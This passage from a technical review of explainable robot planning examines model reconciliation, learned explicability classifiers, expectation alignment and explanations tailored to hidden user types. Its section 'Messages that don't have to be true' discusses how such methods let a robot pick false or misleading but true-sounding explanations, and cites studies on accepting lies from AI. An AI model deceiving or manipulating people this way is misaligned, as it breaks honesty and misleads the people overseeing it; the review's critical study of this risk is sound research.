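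Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To give everyone a similar starting model, they told participants that the robot couldn't pass through racks, had to go to the station when its battery ran low and had to take the shortest route to its goal, and that a green sign meant a full battery. Participants then watched an example and took a short test on these facts.

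They then labelled eight trips. On every trip the robot had a full battery but was carrying a fragile box, so it went to the station for a reason that the instructions hadn't mentioned. On dark grey cells it slipped with probability 0.25. When it slipped, its picture tilted but it still moved on to the next cell, unlike in the original warehouse example, where a slip delayed it.

The first trip came without a message. Before each of the other seven trips, participants read one of the seven messages, in random order. This differs slightly from the random-subset design described above. If earlier messages still count, each participant went from no messages to all seven through only 8 of the 128 possible sets. There are 35 possible sets of three messages, so with a few dozen participants, only about one person on average labelled steps after reading any particular set of three.

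The number of messages also rose with the number of trips. By the sixth trip a participant had read five messages, but she had also seen the robot visit the station five times, and she might have stopped marking the visit because she was used to it. The random order makes it possible to compare different messages at the same point in the session, but it doesn't separate the effect of reading more messages from the effect of watching more trips.

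Sreedharan and colleagues left out seven people who had found nothing inexplicable on the first trip. They had some reason to, since a person who isn't puzzled needs no explanation, and they suspected that these people weren't very invested in the task. But real users will include people like that, and a robot that relies on the classifier would offer them messages they don't need. The reported accuracy doesn't reflect those errors.

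They trained a decision tree on the data from the other 38. Its inputs were the robot's current and previous positions, its action, whether it had slipped and the messages. The tree predicted that the visit to the station would be inexplicable without a message, and explicable to someone who had read that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection there. (It also predicted that the inspection rule would be enough by itself, presumably because people guessed the rest.)

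Under the formal definition, a slip is inexplicable if the observer's model gives slipping a probability of zero, but the tree predicted that people would accept slips even without a message about them. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that few participants saw a slip before reading about slipping, because two of the seven messages mentioned it. Most of those few participants marked the slip as explicable. This may be because a slip in the study had no effect on the robot's route, so the result is weak evidence about slips that cause a delay or damage a box.

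### How accurate the predictions were

The tree had an average score of 0.935 in tenfold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the rest. On a separate random split with 10% of the data for testing, its precision was 0.9637 and its recall was 0.9568.

These numbers are less impressive than they look because about 93% of the labels in that test set were "explicable". A program that always output "explicable" would have an accuracy of about 0.93. If the other data had a similar balance and the cross-validation score is an accuracy, the tree was only about half a percentage point better than this.

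Precision and recall can say more, but only if we know which label they refer to. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. Sreedharan and colleagues don't say whether "positive" means explicable or inexplicable. The figures could also be averages over both labels, weighted by how common each label is. For a test set of 1,000 steps with 70 inexplicable ones, the possibilities work out as follows:

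| Interpretation | Inexplicable steps found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explicable" is positive | 36 of 70 | 40 | 92.6% |
| "Inexplicable" is positive | 67 of 70 | 3 | 99.4% |
| Weighted average of both | 59 of 70 | 32 | 95.7% |
| Always answering "explicable" | 0 of 70 | 0 | 93.0% |

The first interpretation seems most likely. The labelling function uses 1 for explicable, and software usually treats 1 as the positive label. The first interpretation also gives an accuracy close to the cross-validation score, while the second gives one far above it. If the first is right, the tree missed about half of the steps that puzzled people, and about half of its warnings were false.

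Even so, it would be more useful than a program that always answers "explicable" and so never recommends a message. Some of the errors may also be harmless. If 60 out of 100 observers find a step inexplicable, the best prediction from these inputs is "inexplicable". That is wrong for the other 40, but a robot that has to explain itself to a typical observer would still be right to explain the step. The published figures don't show how many errors came from disagreement between people and how many from a poor tree.

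Sreedharan and colleagues call the test split random, which suggests that they drew individual steps, and they don't say whether the cross-validation kept each participant's answers together. If it didn't, the tree could learn from some of a person's answers and then be tested on the rest. Many test steps would also be exact repeats of training steps, because the layout and the policy never changed. A robot that meets a new employee has none of her answers, so a fair test would hold out all the data from some participants.

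Sreedharan and colleagues didn't run the most direct test of the method, which would be to give new people the explanations it chooses. They argue that if the classifier is accurate and the user's model is like that of the training observers, finding a good explanation is just a matter of search. But the search picks the subset of messages with the lowest predicted total, so it tends to favour subsets whose total the classifier underestimates. This is a real risk when only one or two people have labelled steps after reading a particular subset. An experiment could count how many steps still puzzle people after they read the chosen messages, the same number of random ones, or the full list.

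### Messages that don't have to be true

Unlike the exact method, the 2019 method lets the robot tell the person something that contradicts its own model. Its objective depends on the cost assigned to the messages and the reactions the classifier predicts, neither of which depends on whether the messages are true.

Suppose a designer adds the message "the robot's battery is low" to the list and collects people's reactions to it. An employee who can't see the battery and knows that the robot recharges at the station will find the detour explicable after this message. Explaining the real reason may take two messages, one saying that the box is fragile and another that fragile boxes need inspection. If every message has the same cost and $\alpha$ is high enough, the robot will choose the lie. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the similarity between the mechanisms behind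 useful explanations and lies "rather troubling".

The comparison comes from *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), which considers lies told for a team's benefit. In one scenario, a rescuer takes a roundabout route through a damaged building, and a teammate asks why. An honest explanation has to list several places where rubble blocks the way. The rescuer would satisfy the teammate with a single message by falsely claiming that one particular door is blocked.

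Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to imagine such situations. Some imagined lying to a human teammate, some judged a robot that lied to a human, and some imagined lying to a robot. Opinion leaned towards accepting the false explanation, most clearly among those who imagined lying to a robot, about 60% of whom were in favour. When told that the teammate would probably find out, people still supported only lying to a robot. These answers about imagined situations don't show how an employee would react on discovering that her warehouse robot had lied to her.

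Kambhampati, who also worked on the 2019 method, said in ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it". The labelling model suggests that a robot can find a falsehood that works even without a description of the person's beliefs, as long as it can predict her reactions.

The obvious remedy is to allow only true messages on the list, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati do in their later version. They also observe that lying can be harder to compute than telling the truth, because a liar can choose from every possible change to the model while an honest robot can only use real differences. This offers little protection here, because the search compares subsets of a fixed list and takes the same time whether the messages are true or false.

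The robot can mislead people even if it chooses only from true messages. For example, on a trip when its battery is full, it could truthfully say that it goes to the station whenever its battery runs low. An employee who can't see the battery level might conclude that it is low and mark the detour as explicable. The classifier would then learn that this message works, because the label records only whether the step makes sense to her, not whether she is right about why the robot took it. Researchers could catch such cases by also asking observers why they think the robot made the detour.

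## What the representation assumes about the human

Writing the employee's beliefs as an MDP lets the robot calculate which message would change her mind. The calculation depends on assumptions about how she describes the task, how well she reasons about it and what she does with a new fact. Experiments contradict some of these assumptions, and researchers have found ways to relax most of them.

### Shared states, actions and vocabulary

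The reconciliation operator copies a parameter from the robot's MDP into the human's, so both MDPs need an entry for the same state and action. If all states and actions match, the robot can compare the two models entry by entry and could tell the human about any difference.

The human's states don't have to match the robot's exactly. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) also compare a human's MDP with a robot's in *Expectation Alignment*, and note that their formulation works as long as each robot state corresponds to one human state. For example, the robot can track its position on 81 cells while the employee thinks only of the racks, the station and the chute.

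Vocabulary is a harder problem, because a robot that learned its task with a neural network may represent a state as a long list of numbers that mean nothing to the human. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) let people supply the vocabulary. A person lists concepts that seem relevant, and the system trains a classifier to detect each one in the agent's internal states. The person then proposes an alternative plan, and the system uses those concepts to explain why it fails or costs more.

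In one example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key, and someone asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The system's internal model predicts that the move would fail, but the system still has to find a concept that accounts for the failure. It starts with every concept that is absent from the failing state, then samples nearby states in which moving left works. If a concept is absent from one of those states too, the move can't require it, so the system drops it. The concept that remains is "no skull on the left". If the alternative is possible but has a high cost, the system looks for concepts that guarantee a high cost. For example, attacking with a skull on the left has a cost of at least 500, while the agent's whole plan has a cost of 20.

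If no concept remains, the person's list is incomplete, and the system reports this. But a concept can remain by coincidence. Suppose the warehouse robot can't drive on wet floor, the employee has listed "dark" but not "wet", and the wet cells happen to be the dark ones. The robot would tell her that it can't drive on dark cells, and she might readily believe this if she already suspected it. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues warn that explanations in a user's own concepts can reinforce her confirmation bias. They therefore calculate a probability for each explanation. In one case the system had ruled out all the other explanations but gave the correct one a probability of only 0.511, because the concept was so common that its presence was weak evidence.

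In a test of the explanations, graduate students played a puzzle game that requires turning on a switch before pushing a box. Students who attempted an impossible move saw either the missing condition in words or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that matter to an AI agent. The 23 students who got words finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who got maps took 134 seconds. The maps also highlighted the switch, so stating the condition in words seems to have helped. In a separate comparison, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that included the missing condition to a shorter one that only identified the failed action.

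This approach solves the vocabulary problem by treating the human's model as empty, so it doesn't consider what she already believes. A designer can also avoid the problem by making the MDP readable from the start or converting it into a readable one later. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists both as ways of explaining a policy.

### Judging each step from the current state

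In an MDP, the current state contains everything that matters for the next decision. If the employee also judges each step from the current state alone, each step can be a separate training example, and a decision tree is enough to predict her labels.

The representation is inadequate when the person keeps track of something that the robot's state omits. Sreedharan and colleagues tried a variant of the warehouse in which the person believes the robot should visit two locations and remembers which ones it has visited. Suppose she sees the same move towards the chute on ten trips, and the robot has already made both visits on six of them. She marks the move explicable six times and inexplicable four times. A classifier given only the current step labels the move the same way every time, so it will be wrong on at least four trips.

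For this variant they replaced the decision tree with conditional random fields, the sequence models that Zhang and colleagues had used, and reached an accuracy of 80%. The result suggests that a simple sequence model can learn some of what the human remembers. But they don't report how many steps were inexplicable or how well a decision tree did on the same data, so it is hard to say how much using the sequence helped.

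A designer who knows what people keep track of can also add it to the state. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, with a yes-or-no variable for each place the robot may have to visit. Each variable doubles the number of states, so adding two would increase the warehouse's states from 324 to 1,296.

How much people reconsider a robot's earlier actions may depend on how busy they are. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, had people supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. One group received explanations that had to account for all of the rover's actions so far, and another received explanations that had to account only for the next action. These groups judged 85.8% and 85.2% of the actions correctly, a difference that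 was not significant. This fits the idea that busy people don't reconsider earlier actions, but the groups had only 20 and 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Planning without mistakes

If the human plans perfectly in their own model, any disagreement about a decision must come from a false belief, and some set of corrections will resolve it. But people also get confused because they can't work out everything that follows from what they believe. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) identifies people's inferential limitations and differences between models together as the root cause of the need for explanations.

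In the earlier discounting example, the direct route takes 10 moves and the detour takes 20, and the detour is better when $\gamma$ is 0.95. Suppose an employee agrees with the robot on every number but only thinks 12 moves ahead. She sees a delivery on the direct route and nothing on the detour, so the detour seems wrong to her. The robot needs to tell her about a consequence, for example that the detour ends in a delivery valuable enough to justify the delay, because she has no false belief to correct.

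Sreedharan and colleagues think the labelling method could also choose among messages of this kind, but they don't see a clear way to generate them automatically. Messages about the model can be generated directly from its parameters, but there is no similar list of the consequences a person might have overlooked. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) similarly argues that in complex tasks, corrections to the model need to come with help in reasoning about it.

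People who gave explanations seem to have noticed the gap too. In the search-and-rescue experiments in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, participants who explained plans by correcting a map mostly agreed that the corrections were necessary, but they were less confident that the corrections were sufficient.

A robot could also try to model the person's limits. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue one when finding the orange one would take a harder search. No pair of rewards for the stars makes all of its routes optimal, but a preference for orange combined with a limit on how far it looks ahead explains them. The paper's method infers this limit from the agent's behaviour.

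Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions use a planning function that returns whatever policies the person thinks the robot might choose, so they don't assume perfect planning. The function can return the set of optimal policies, but it can also describe someone who usually prefers better actions and sometimes makes mistakes.

### Messages that change only what they mention

The operator changes only the beliefs that a message mentions, so the robot can calculate the employee's new model exactly. In the 2019 user study, though, people seem to have concluded more than the messages told them. According to the decision tree, the inspection rule was enough to make the visit to the station explicable, even to people who hadn't read that this box was fragile. If they had updated their beliefs as the operator assumes, they would still have thought the box was ordinary and found the visit inexplicable.

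They probably inferred that the box was fragile from the robot's behavior, because its battery was full, it was going to the station anyway, and fragile boxes have to go there. This inference lets the robot send one message fewer than the minimally complete explanation, which contains both facts. The inference depends on the person assuming that the robot is acting sensibly. If she suspected a malfunction, she would have less reason to conclude anything about the box.

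People who accepted slips that no message had mentioned may never have considered slips impossible, or they may have seen one and concluded that the floor was slippery. In the second case, the robot's behaviour changed their model without a message.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) studied more directly how people respond to explanations in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*. Participants might read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, and then learn that this person can concentrate. The explanation could be that people with good coping strategies can concentrate even when worried. In an experiment with 60 people, 85.5% of the revisions were "non-minimal". The researchers counted any change to a general rule as non-minimal, and the explanations they gave were exceptions to those rules, so the high figure is less surprising than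 it sounds.

Another experiment, also with 60 people, gives better evidence. The researchers split each rule into specific cases and counted how many statements people changed. When one change would have removed the contradiction, people made an average of 2.14 changes in the simpler problems and 2.87 in the more complex ones. When at most two changes were needed, they made an average of 3.81. The extra changes may be reasonable, since an exception that applies to one worried person may well apply to others. Similarly, an employee who hears that the robot slips on one grey cell might expect it to slip on the rest.

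Such extra changes can make a correct explanation fail. The employee in the earlier example thinks that the shortcut saves 1 unit, that the slip probability is 0.02 and that the penalty is 100. Telling her that the penalty is only 20 should convince her, because her expected loss falls to 0.4. But the message may also make her wonder how often the robot slips. If she raises her estimate above 0.05, her expected loss is more than 1 and she still rejects the shortcut.

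*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) proposes that the robot update its model of a person by following the explanation, rather than by making the smallest possible change. This seems closer to what people do, but the robot would still have to predict how far a particular person will generalize.

### The order of the messages

If the order of messages makes no difference, the robot only has to choose which ones to give. The seven messages in the warehouse study form 128 sets but 13,700 sequences. Sreedharan and colleagues consider the assumption that order doesn't matter easy to meet because the messages are mostly facts about the model. The same facts produce the same model in any order, but a person may rethink the plan after each one.

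*Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two friends. Amy suggests going shopping. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. If Monica had mentioned the holiday first, Amy could have dropped the idea immediately.

Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues expected a message to be harder to understand if it changes the listener's plan a lot. They collected explanations from people and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to learn which order of messages people prefer. One task was to guide someone out of an office building after an earthquake. In three new scenarios, the learned order matched 23 of 27 human explanations (85.2%).

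In a second task, participants had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant and were told one at a time which places were dangerous. With the learned order, 26 out of 27 found the right plan, compared with 41 out of 48 with a random order and 8 out of 12 when the places came in order of distance from the start. People who got the learned order also reported a significantly lower workload.

The advantage in accuracy over a random order could easily be due to chance, since a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14. The researchers used only 87 of the 163 responses, leaving out people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slows people down, the four-minute cutoff could have hidden some of its effect.

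The rover study looked at when to give each part of an explanation. Of the rover's 30 actions, 2 were deliberate mistakes:

| When people got the explanation | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In parts, spread evenly over the trip | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts, timed to the actions they explain | 85.2–87.2% | 4.9–5.3 |

The last row covers three versions of the method. Breaking up an explanation without regard to its content made people's judgements worse, while timing the parts to the actions improved them. These figures exclude anyone who missed either of the two mistakes, so they describe fairly attentive supervisors. A robot that explains itself in parts must also ensure that a later part doesn't make an earlier action look wrong again. One version does this by working backwards from the robot's full model to look for facts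 it can safely leave until later.

Order seems to matter less when the pieces of information are independent. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 713 people corrected what they thought were an image classifier's guesses about where a face was. Some saw more of the wrong guesses early and others saw more later. The order had a small effect on how far people agreed with the classifier, and only within a single session. Its effects on the quality of their corrections were small and inconsistent. But each picture was a separate problem, whereas one fact about a robot can change the significance of another.

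A robot could account for message order with fairly little computation by choosing a set of messages first and then their sequence, since three messages have only six possible orders. The 2019 classifier wouldn't help it choose the sequence, because the classifier's inputs include which messages a person has read but not the order in which they read them.

### Whose model is correct

Model reconciliation always changes the human's model to match the robot's, which helps if the robot is right. But if someone moved a rack overnight and the robot hasn't detected the change, a successful explanation will pass the robot's mistake on to the employee. Besch and colleagues point out that a user may not know that the robot lacks information about an object or an action, so she can't tell that the robot's model needs correcting. An explanation can at least expose such errors, and Zakershahrak and colleagues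 note that it may lead the listener to report one.

A different problem arises if the human gave the robot its reward function. She chose it based on what she believed the robot's actions would do, so correcting those beliefs may show that she chose the wrong reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan call their framework for this problem expectation alignment. They call everything in the MDP except the reward the domain. The human has expectations about which states the robot should visit or avoid, and she writes a reward function that would meet them in the domain as she imagines it. The robot then maximizes that reward in its own domain. The reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal in the robot's domain violates one of her expectations.

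An expectation is a triple $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$. It requires the discounted frequency with which the robot visits the states in $S_e$ to stand in the relation $\mathcal{O}$ to the number $k$. For example, the expectation is $\langle \{s\}, =, 0 \rangle$ if the human wants the robot to avoid state $s$, and $\langle \{s\}, >, 0 \rangle$ if she wants the robot to visit it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use an example with two switches to prove that a single reward function may not satisfy a person's expectations in both her model of the domain and the real domain. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but she believes the reverse. To get the safe outcome in her model, she has to reward pressing the switch that is actually unsafe. A reward that makes the robot press the safe switch would look wrong to her.

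This example depends on their formulation, which assigns rewards to state-action pairs. The robot can't act in the end states, so she can only reward pressing one switch or the other. If she could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both domains.

Rewarding states doesn't always solve the problem, though. Suppose she wants the robot to visit both the station and the chute, and it gets a fixed reward for every moment it spends at each. She thinks it reaches the station first and can either wait there or move on to the chute, where it has to stay. In her model, the reward at the chute must be higher or the robot may never leave the station. If the robot actually reaches the chute first and has to stay at the station once it moves there, the reward at the station must be higher. No pair of rewards meets both conditions, although her expectation that the robot visits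 both places is reasonable in either domain.

The robot should therefore try to satisfy her expectations instead of maximizing the reward she wrote. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses that reward to infer what she might have wanted. It finds the states that every optimal policy in her domain visits, which she may want the robot to reach, and the states that no optimal policy there visits, which she may want it to avoid. It then looks for a policy in the robot's domain that visits all of the first group and none of the second. If there isn't one, it asks her about states that cause a conflict.

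In tests on five kinds of grid world with simulated answers, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size. A simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that tries to infer the reward a person really meant, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. However, the algorithm requires the human's domain and planning function, so on its own it doesn't help a robot that knows neither.

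People may also leave out wishes they think are certain to come true. Tulli and colleagues describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. She doesn't know about the metro, so she has no reason to mention the river or the city centre. An assistant could explain that the metro exists and gets her there faster. If she accepts this but still wants to walk, the assistant should change its plan.

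### What the labelling model still needs

The labelling model drops two of these assumptions: that people plan perfectly, and that a message changes only the beliefs it mentions. It can learn shared mistakes and inferences from people's labels, but it can't resolve every kind of confusion because its messages are still facts about the robot's model. If the employee only thinks 12 moves ahead, the most accurate classifier would predict that none of these messages will help.

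The representation still partly assumes shared states and vocabulary. The employee no longer has to think in terms of a full MDP, but she has to understand the messages, and the robot's description of each step has to include whatever she is reacting to. The 2019 version also still assumes that order doesn't matter. Unless designers replace the decision tree with a sequence model, it assumes that she judges each step from the current state too.

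The labelling model doesn't test whether the robot's decisions are correct. If the robot's model is wrong, a more accurate classifier only makes the robot better at justifying a bad decision. The classifier's predictions also apply only to people whose view of the robot is similar to that of the earlier observers.

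## Choosing explanations step by step when the kind of user is hidden

The warehouse robot may have to explain its decisions to both a new part-timer and a technician. One labelling model can't serve both, and neither user is likely to know which category a designer would put them in. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) extends the 2019 method to this situation. The system sorts a group of observers into types, assumes that users of the same type share one model of the robot, and trains a labelling model for each type. It then infers a new user's type from their reactions during the explanation.

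The main example is a rescue robot that takes a victim to a shelter. The robot earns extra reward for useful stops such as putting out a fire, picking up a first-aid kit or refuelling, and it can drive through rubble and puddles without harm. Each of the five types of supervisor has two false beliefs. Type B thinks the robot is penalised for picking up the first-aid kit and for driving into a fenced cell. Type E thinks it is penalised for refuelling and for driving through puddles.

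### Sorting observers by the messages they need

The system doesn't have the observers' beliefs, so it compares the messages they need. For each observer, it trains a classifier on her labels alone, then looks for the smallest set of messages that makes the classifier predict that every step in her data will be explicable to her. It writes this set as a string of ones and zeros. With four messages, about the first-aid kit, fences, refuelling and puddles, the string would be 1100 for an observer of type B and 0011 for one of type E. A clustering algorithm then groups observers with similar strings.

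This requires more from observers than the 2019 method did. Each observer has to supply enough labels to train her own classifier, and she does so by answering hypothetical questions of the form "If the robot had told you these facts, would you find this step explicable?" Hypothetical questions are a practical way to get one person's reactions to many different sets of facts, because she can't unread a message. But people may not predict their own reactions well.

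The smallest set may also not be unique. In an earlier example, an employee would accept the shortcut after hearing either the true saving or the true penalty. Two people with exactly her beliefs could get the strings 10 and 01, and the algorithm might put them in different groups.

The clustering algorithm needs the number of groups as an input, but nobody knows the number of types in advance. Soni and colleagues try every number from one up to the number of observers and count the disagreements each time. A disagreement is a pair of opposite labels that two observers in the same group gave to the same step after the same messages. In an invented example, there are 60 disagreements with one group, 22 with two, 4 with three and 3 with four. The system would choose three groups, because the count falls steeply up to that point and hardly at all afterwards. Simply minimizing the count would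 favour putting every observer in a separate group.

Disagreements can only appear where two people have judged the same step after receiving the same messages. If researchers pick the messages at random, such overlap may be rare because there are so many possible sets of messages.

Once the groups are fixed, the system trains a labelling model for each group on that group's pooled labels. It also needs an estimate of how reliable each model's predictions are, and the experiments used the model's accuracy on test data.

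### The explanation as a decision problem

The robot shows the new person its trip one step at a time. Before each step it can give her messages, and after each step she labels everything she has seen so far. If she is of type $t$, the total cost of explaining a trip of $m$ steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ \lambda \, C_e(\Psi_i) + C_{\text{inexp}} \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left( 1 - \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t(x_j, \Psi_1 \cup \dots \cup \Psi_i) \right) \right]$$

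Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th step, $\Psi_i$ is the set of messages the robot gives her at step $i$, $C_e$ is their cost, $C_{\text{inexp}}$ is the cost of an inexplicable step, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_t$ is the labelling model for her type. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes messages more heavily relative to inexplicable steps.

Because she relabels earlier steps at each new step, a puzzling action keeps adding to the cost until the robot explains it. In a ten-step trip, an action that puzzles her at step 3 and is never explained counts eight times, while the same action at step 10 counts once.

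If the robot knew her type, this would be an ordinary MDP. Since it doesn't, Soni and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden and must be inferred from observations. Its parts are:

- The state contains the part of the trip shown so far, her current labels, the messages she has read, the messages waiting for the next step, and her type. Only the type is hidden, and it never changes.
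- The robot's actions are to add a message to those waiting, or to deliver them and show the next step.
- The observations are her labels.
- The rewards are the costs above with a minus sign.

Discounting gives the robot a reason to delay a message until the step it explains. Waiting also helps when explanations can stop working, because the robot avoids telling the user too soon about a fact that might make another step look wrong.

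### Inferring the type from labels

The robot keeps a probability $b(t)$ for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round of labels:

$$b_{k+1}(t) = \frac{1}{Z} \; b_k(t) \prod_{i=1}^{k+1} P_t(l_i \mid x_i, \Psi_{\text{given}})$$

$P_t(l_i \mid x_i, \Psi_{\text{given}})$ is the probability that someone of type $t$ gives step $x_i$ the label $l_i$ after the messages so far, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

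Suppose that the warehouse has only newcomers, who haven't heard that fragile boxes need inspection, and regulars, who have. The robot turns towards the station with a fragile box, says nothing, and the person marks the turn as inexplicable. With invented probabilities, the update is:

| | Newcomer | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the label | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of marking the turn inexplicable | 0.9 | 0.2 |
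| Product | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Probability after the label | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If she had marked the turn as explicable, the products would have been $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ and $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and the probability that she is a newcomer would have fallen to about 0.08.

A weakness of the formula is that it multiplies in the labels of all earlier steps again in every round. Suppose the robot still gives no message, both types find the next step equally explicable, and she leaves her first label unchanged. The probability that she is a newcomer then rises from 0.75 to $0.675 / (0.675 + 0.05)$, or about 0.93, although she has told the robot nothing new. A mistaken label would also count again in each round until she corrected it, so the robot could become confident about the wrong type.

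### Withholding a message to learn the type

If the inspection message makes the turn explicable to everyone, newcomers and regulars will react the same way after hearing it, so the robot won't learn which type of user it has met. The user's label is informative if the robot makes the turn without explaining it. Soni and colleagues point out that when a step puzzles only one of two types, a single label of the unexplained step identifies the user's type.

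The drawback is that the robot may puzzle her when it could have avoided it. To see when this is worth accepting, suppose that each message carries a penalty of 1 and a puzzling step a penalty of 3, counted once for simplicity. Later in the trip there are three more messages that only newcomers need, and a newcomer who doesn't get them will find steps inexplicable, for a total penalty of 10.

If the robot gives the inspection message at once, it incurs a cost of 1 and still assigns probability 0.4 to her being a newcomer. Staying silent later would then have an expected cost of $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, while giving all three later messages costs 3. The robot therefore gives all three, for a total cost of $1 + 3 = 4$.

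If the robot withholds the inspection message, there is a $0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48$ chance that the turn puzzles her. The penalties are then 3 for the puzzling step, 1 for explaining it and 3 for the later messages, which adds $0.48 \times 7 = 3.36$ on average. If she isn't puzzled, the robot gives no messages. There is a 0.04 chance that this is a mistake because she is a newcomer, which adds $0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$. The total is 3.76, so withholding is slightly better.

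### Approximate solvers

Computing the best policy exactly is feasible only for tiny problems. With ten steps, ten messages and five user types, there are about 600 million possible states, because each message can be unused, waiting or delivered, and each step shown can have either label. Soni and colleagues tried three approximations.

QMDP is an established method that assumes the robot will learn the hidden type after its next action, whatever that action is, so it assigns no value to gathering information. For each type, it computes how good an action would be if the robot knew the type, and it averages these values using the robot's current probabilities. In the example above, it would compare only the inspection message's immediate cost of 1 with silence's cost of $0.48 \times 4 = 1.92$, so the robot would give the message and end up with a cost of 4 instead of 3.76. Soni and colleagues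 also left the labels out of the state to make it smaller.

QHR is faster because it replaces the best future policy with a very simple one, in which the robot can give messages before the next step but never again. In the example, the robot would give all four messages before seeing any labels.

POMCP simulates many ways the conversation could continue, so it can detect when staying silent now will help later. Soni and colleagues limited the simulations to two steps and used QMDP's estimate for everything after that, so their version can detect only benefits that arrive quickly.

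The researchers still expected the short-sighted methods to do well. They reasoned that if the robot is wrong about a user's type, its messages will confuse her, and the robot will use her labels to correct its guess.

### Simulated users

Soni and colleagues tested the system with simulated people in the disaster-rescue task and in Four Rooms. Each type of simulated person had three observers, and each observer supplied 300 labels in disaster rescue and 100 in Four Rooms. The labelling models were at least 98% accurate on test data.

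The clustering found the right number of types and grouped every observer correctly in disaster rescue and in Four Rooms with two or three types. In Four Rooms with four types, it merged two of them because the observers of both types had labeled every step they saw as explicable. The mistake is harmless for those trips because neither type needs a message, but it could matter if the robot later did something that only one of the two types would question.

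The researchers measured regret, which is the extra cost compared with an oracle that knows the person's type. Their baseline was a single labelling model trained on everyone's labels together. With $\lambda = 1$ and a cost of 1 for each message and each inexplicable step, the results were:

| | Disaster rescue | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's cost | 1.73 | 0.55 |
| Regret of QMDP | 0.93 | 0.62 |
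| Regret of POMCP | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Regret of QHR | 5.86 | 0.96 |
| Regret of the single model | 12.06 | 7.40 |

POMCP, which looks ahead, did no better than QMDP here. In disaster rescue with $\lambda = 0.5$ it did worse, with a regret of 2.0 compared with 1.06. Each disaster-rescue figure averages only 15 explanations (three trips for each of five user types), so small differences mean little.

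The gap between QMDP and the single model is too large to dismiss in this way, but it is less impressive than it looks. Unexplained steps count again in every round, so two of them early in a trip could account for a regret of 12. The single model is also a weak baseline. The five types have no false beliefs in common, so a message that one type needs is useless to the other four, and a classifier trained on everyone will tend to predict the majority's reaction. If each of the ten false beliefs takes one message to correct, a robot that sent every user all ten messages at the start would have a total cost of 10 at $\lambda = 1$, which is lower than the single model's $1.73 + 12.06 = 13.79$.

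### The user study with assigned types

The study with real people compared QMDP with a stronger baseline. Forty participants watched the rescue robot and labelled its steps as expected or unexpected. Half got personalized explanations from QMDP, which inferred their type from their labels. The other half got "conformant" explanations, which aim to make each step explicable to every type of user at once and so include facts that a particular person doesn't need.

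| Average | Conformant | Personalized | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate the robot (seconds) | 120.48 | 100.85 | 0.04 |
| Steps still inexplicable at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

In the quiz, participants judged which of four statements about the task were true, which tested whether they remembered the facts their type had been missing. Guessing would give an average score of 2, so the conformant group did only a little better than guessing. That group should also have received the facts they needed, which suggests that irrelevant messages made the relevant ones easier to overlook or forget. The evidence for each difference is moderate, because none of the p-values is below about 0.017, the threshold after a standard correction for testing three hypotheses.

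The researchers assigned each participant a type, taught them what that type believes about the robot, tested them on it and told them to update their knowledge whenever the robot explained something. The labelling models came from simulated observers whom the researchers had already sorted correctly. The study therefore supports the claim that people do better with messages chosen for their type, when the types are real and the robot has good models of them. It doesn't test whether actual supervisors fall into a few types or whether the clustering would find them. Soni and colleagues want to drop the assumption of a fixed set of types in later work.

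### Coaching a collaborator about rewards

A person who works alongside the robot also gives it evidence through her own moves, which may show what she has misunderstood. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, used this evidence to build a robot that coaches its partner. The robot corrects her model of their shared task, so it explains why her decision is wrong rather than why its own is right. The method is otherwise much like that of Soni and colleagues, in that the robot cannot observe some fact about the person, updates its belief about that fact, and can give or withhold messages.

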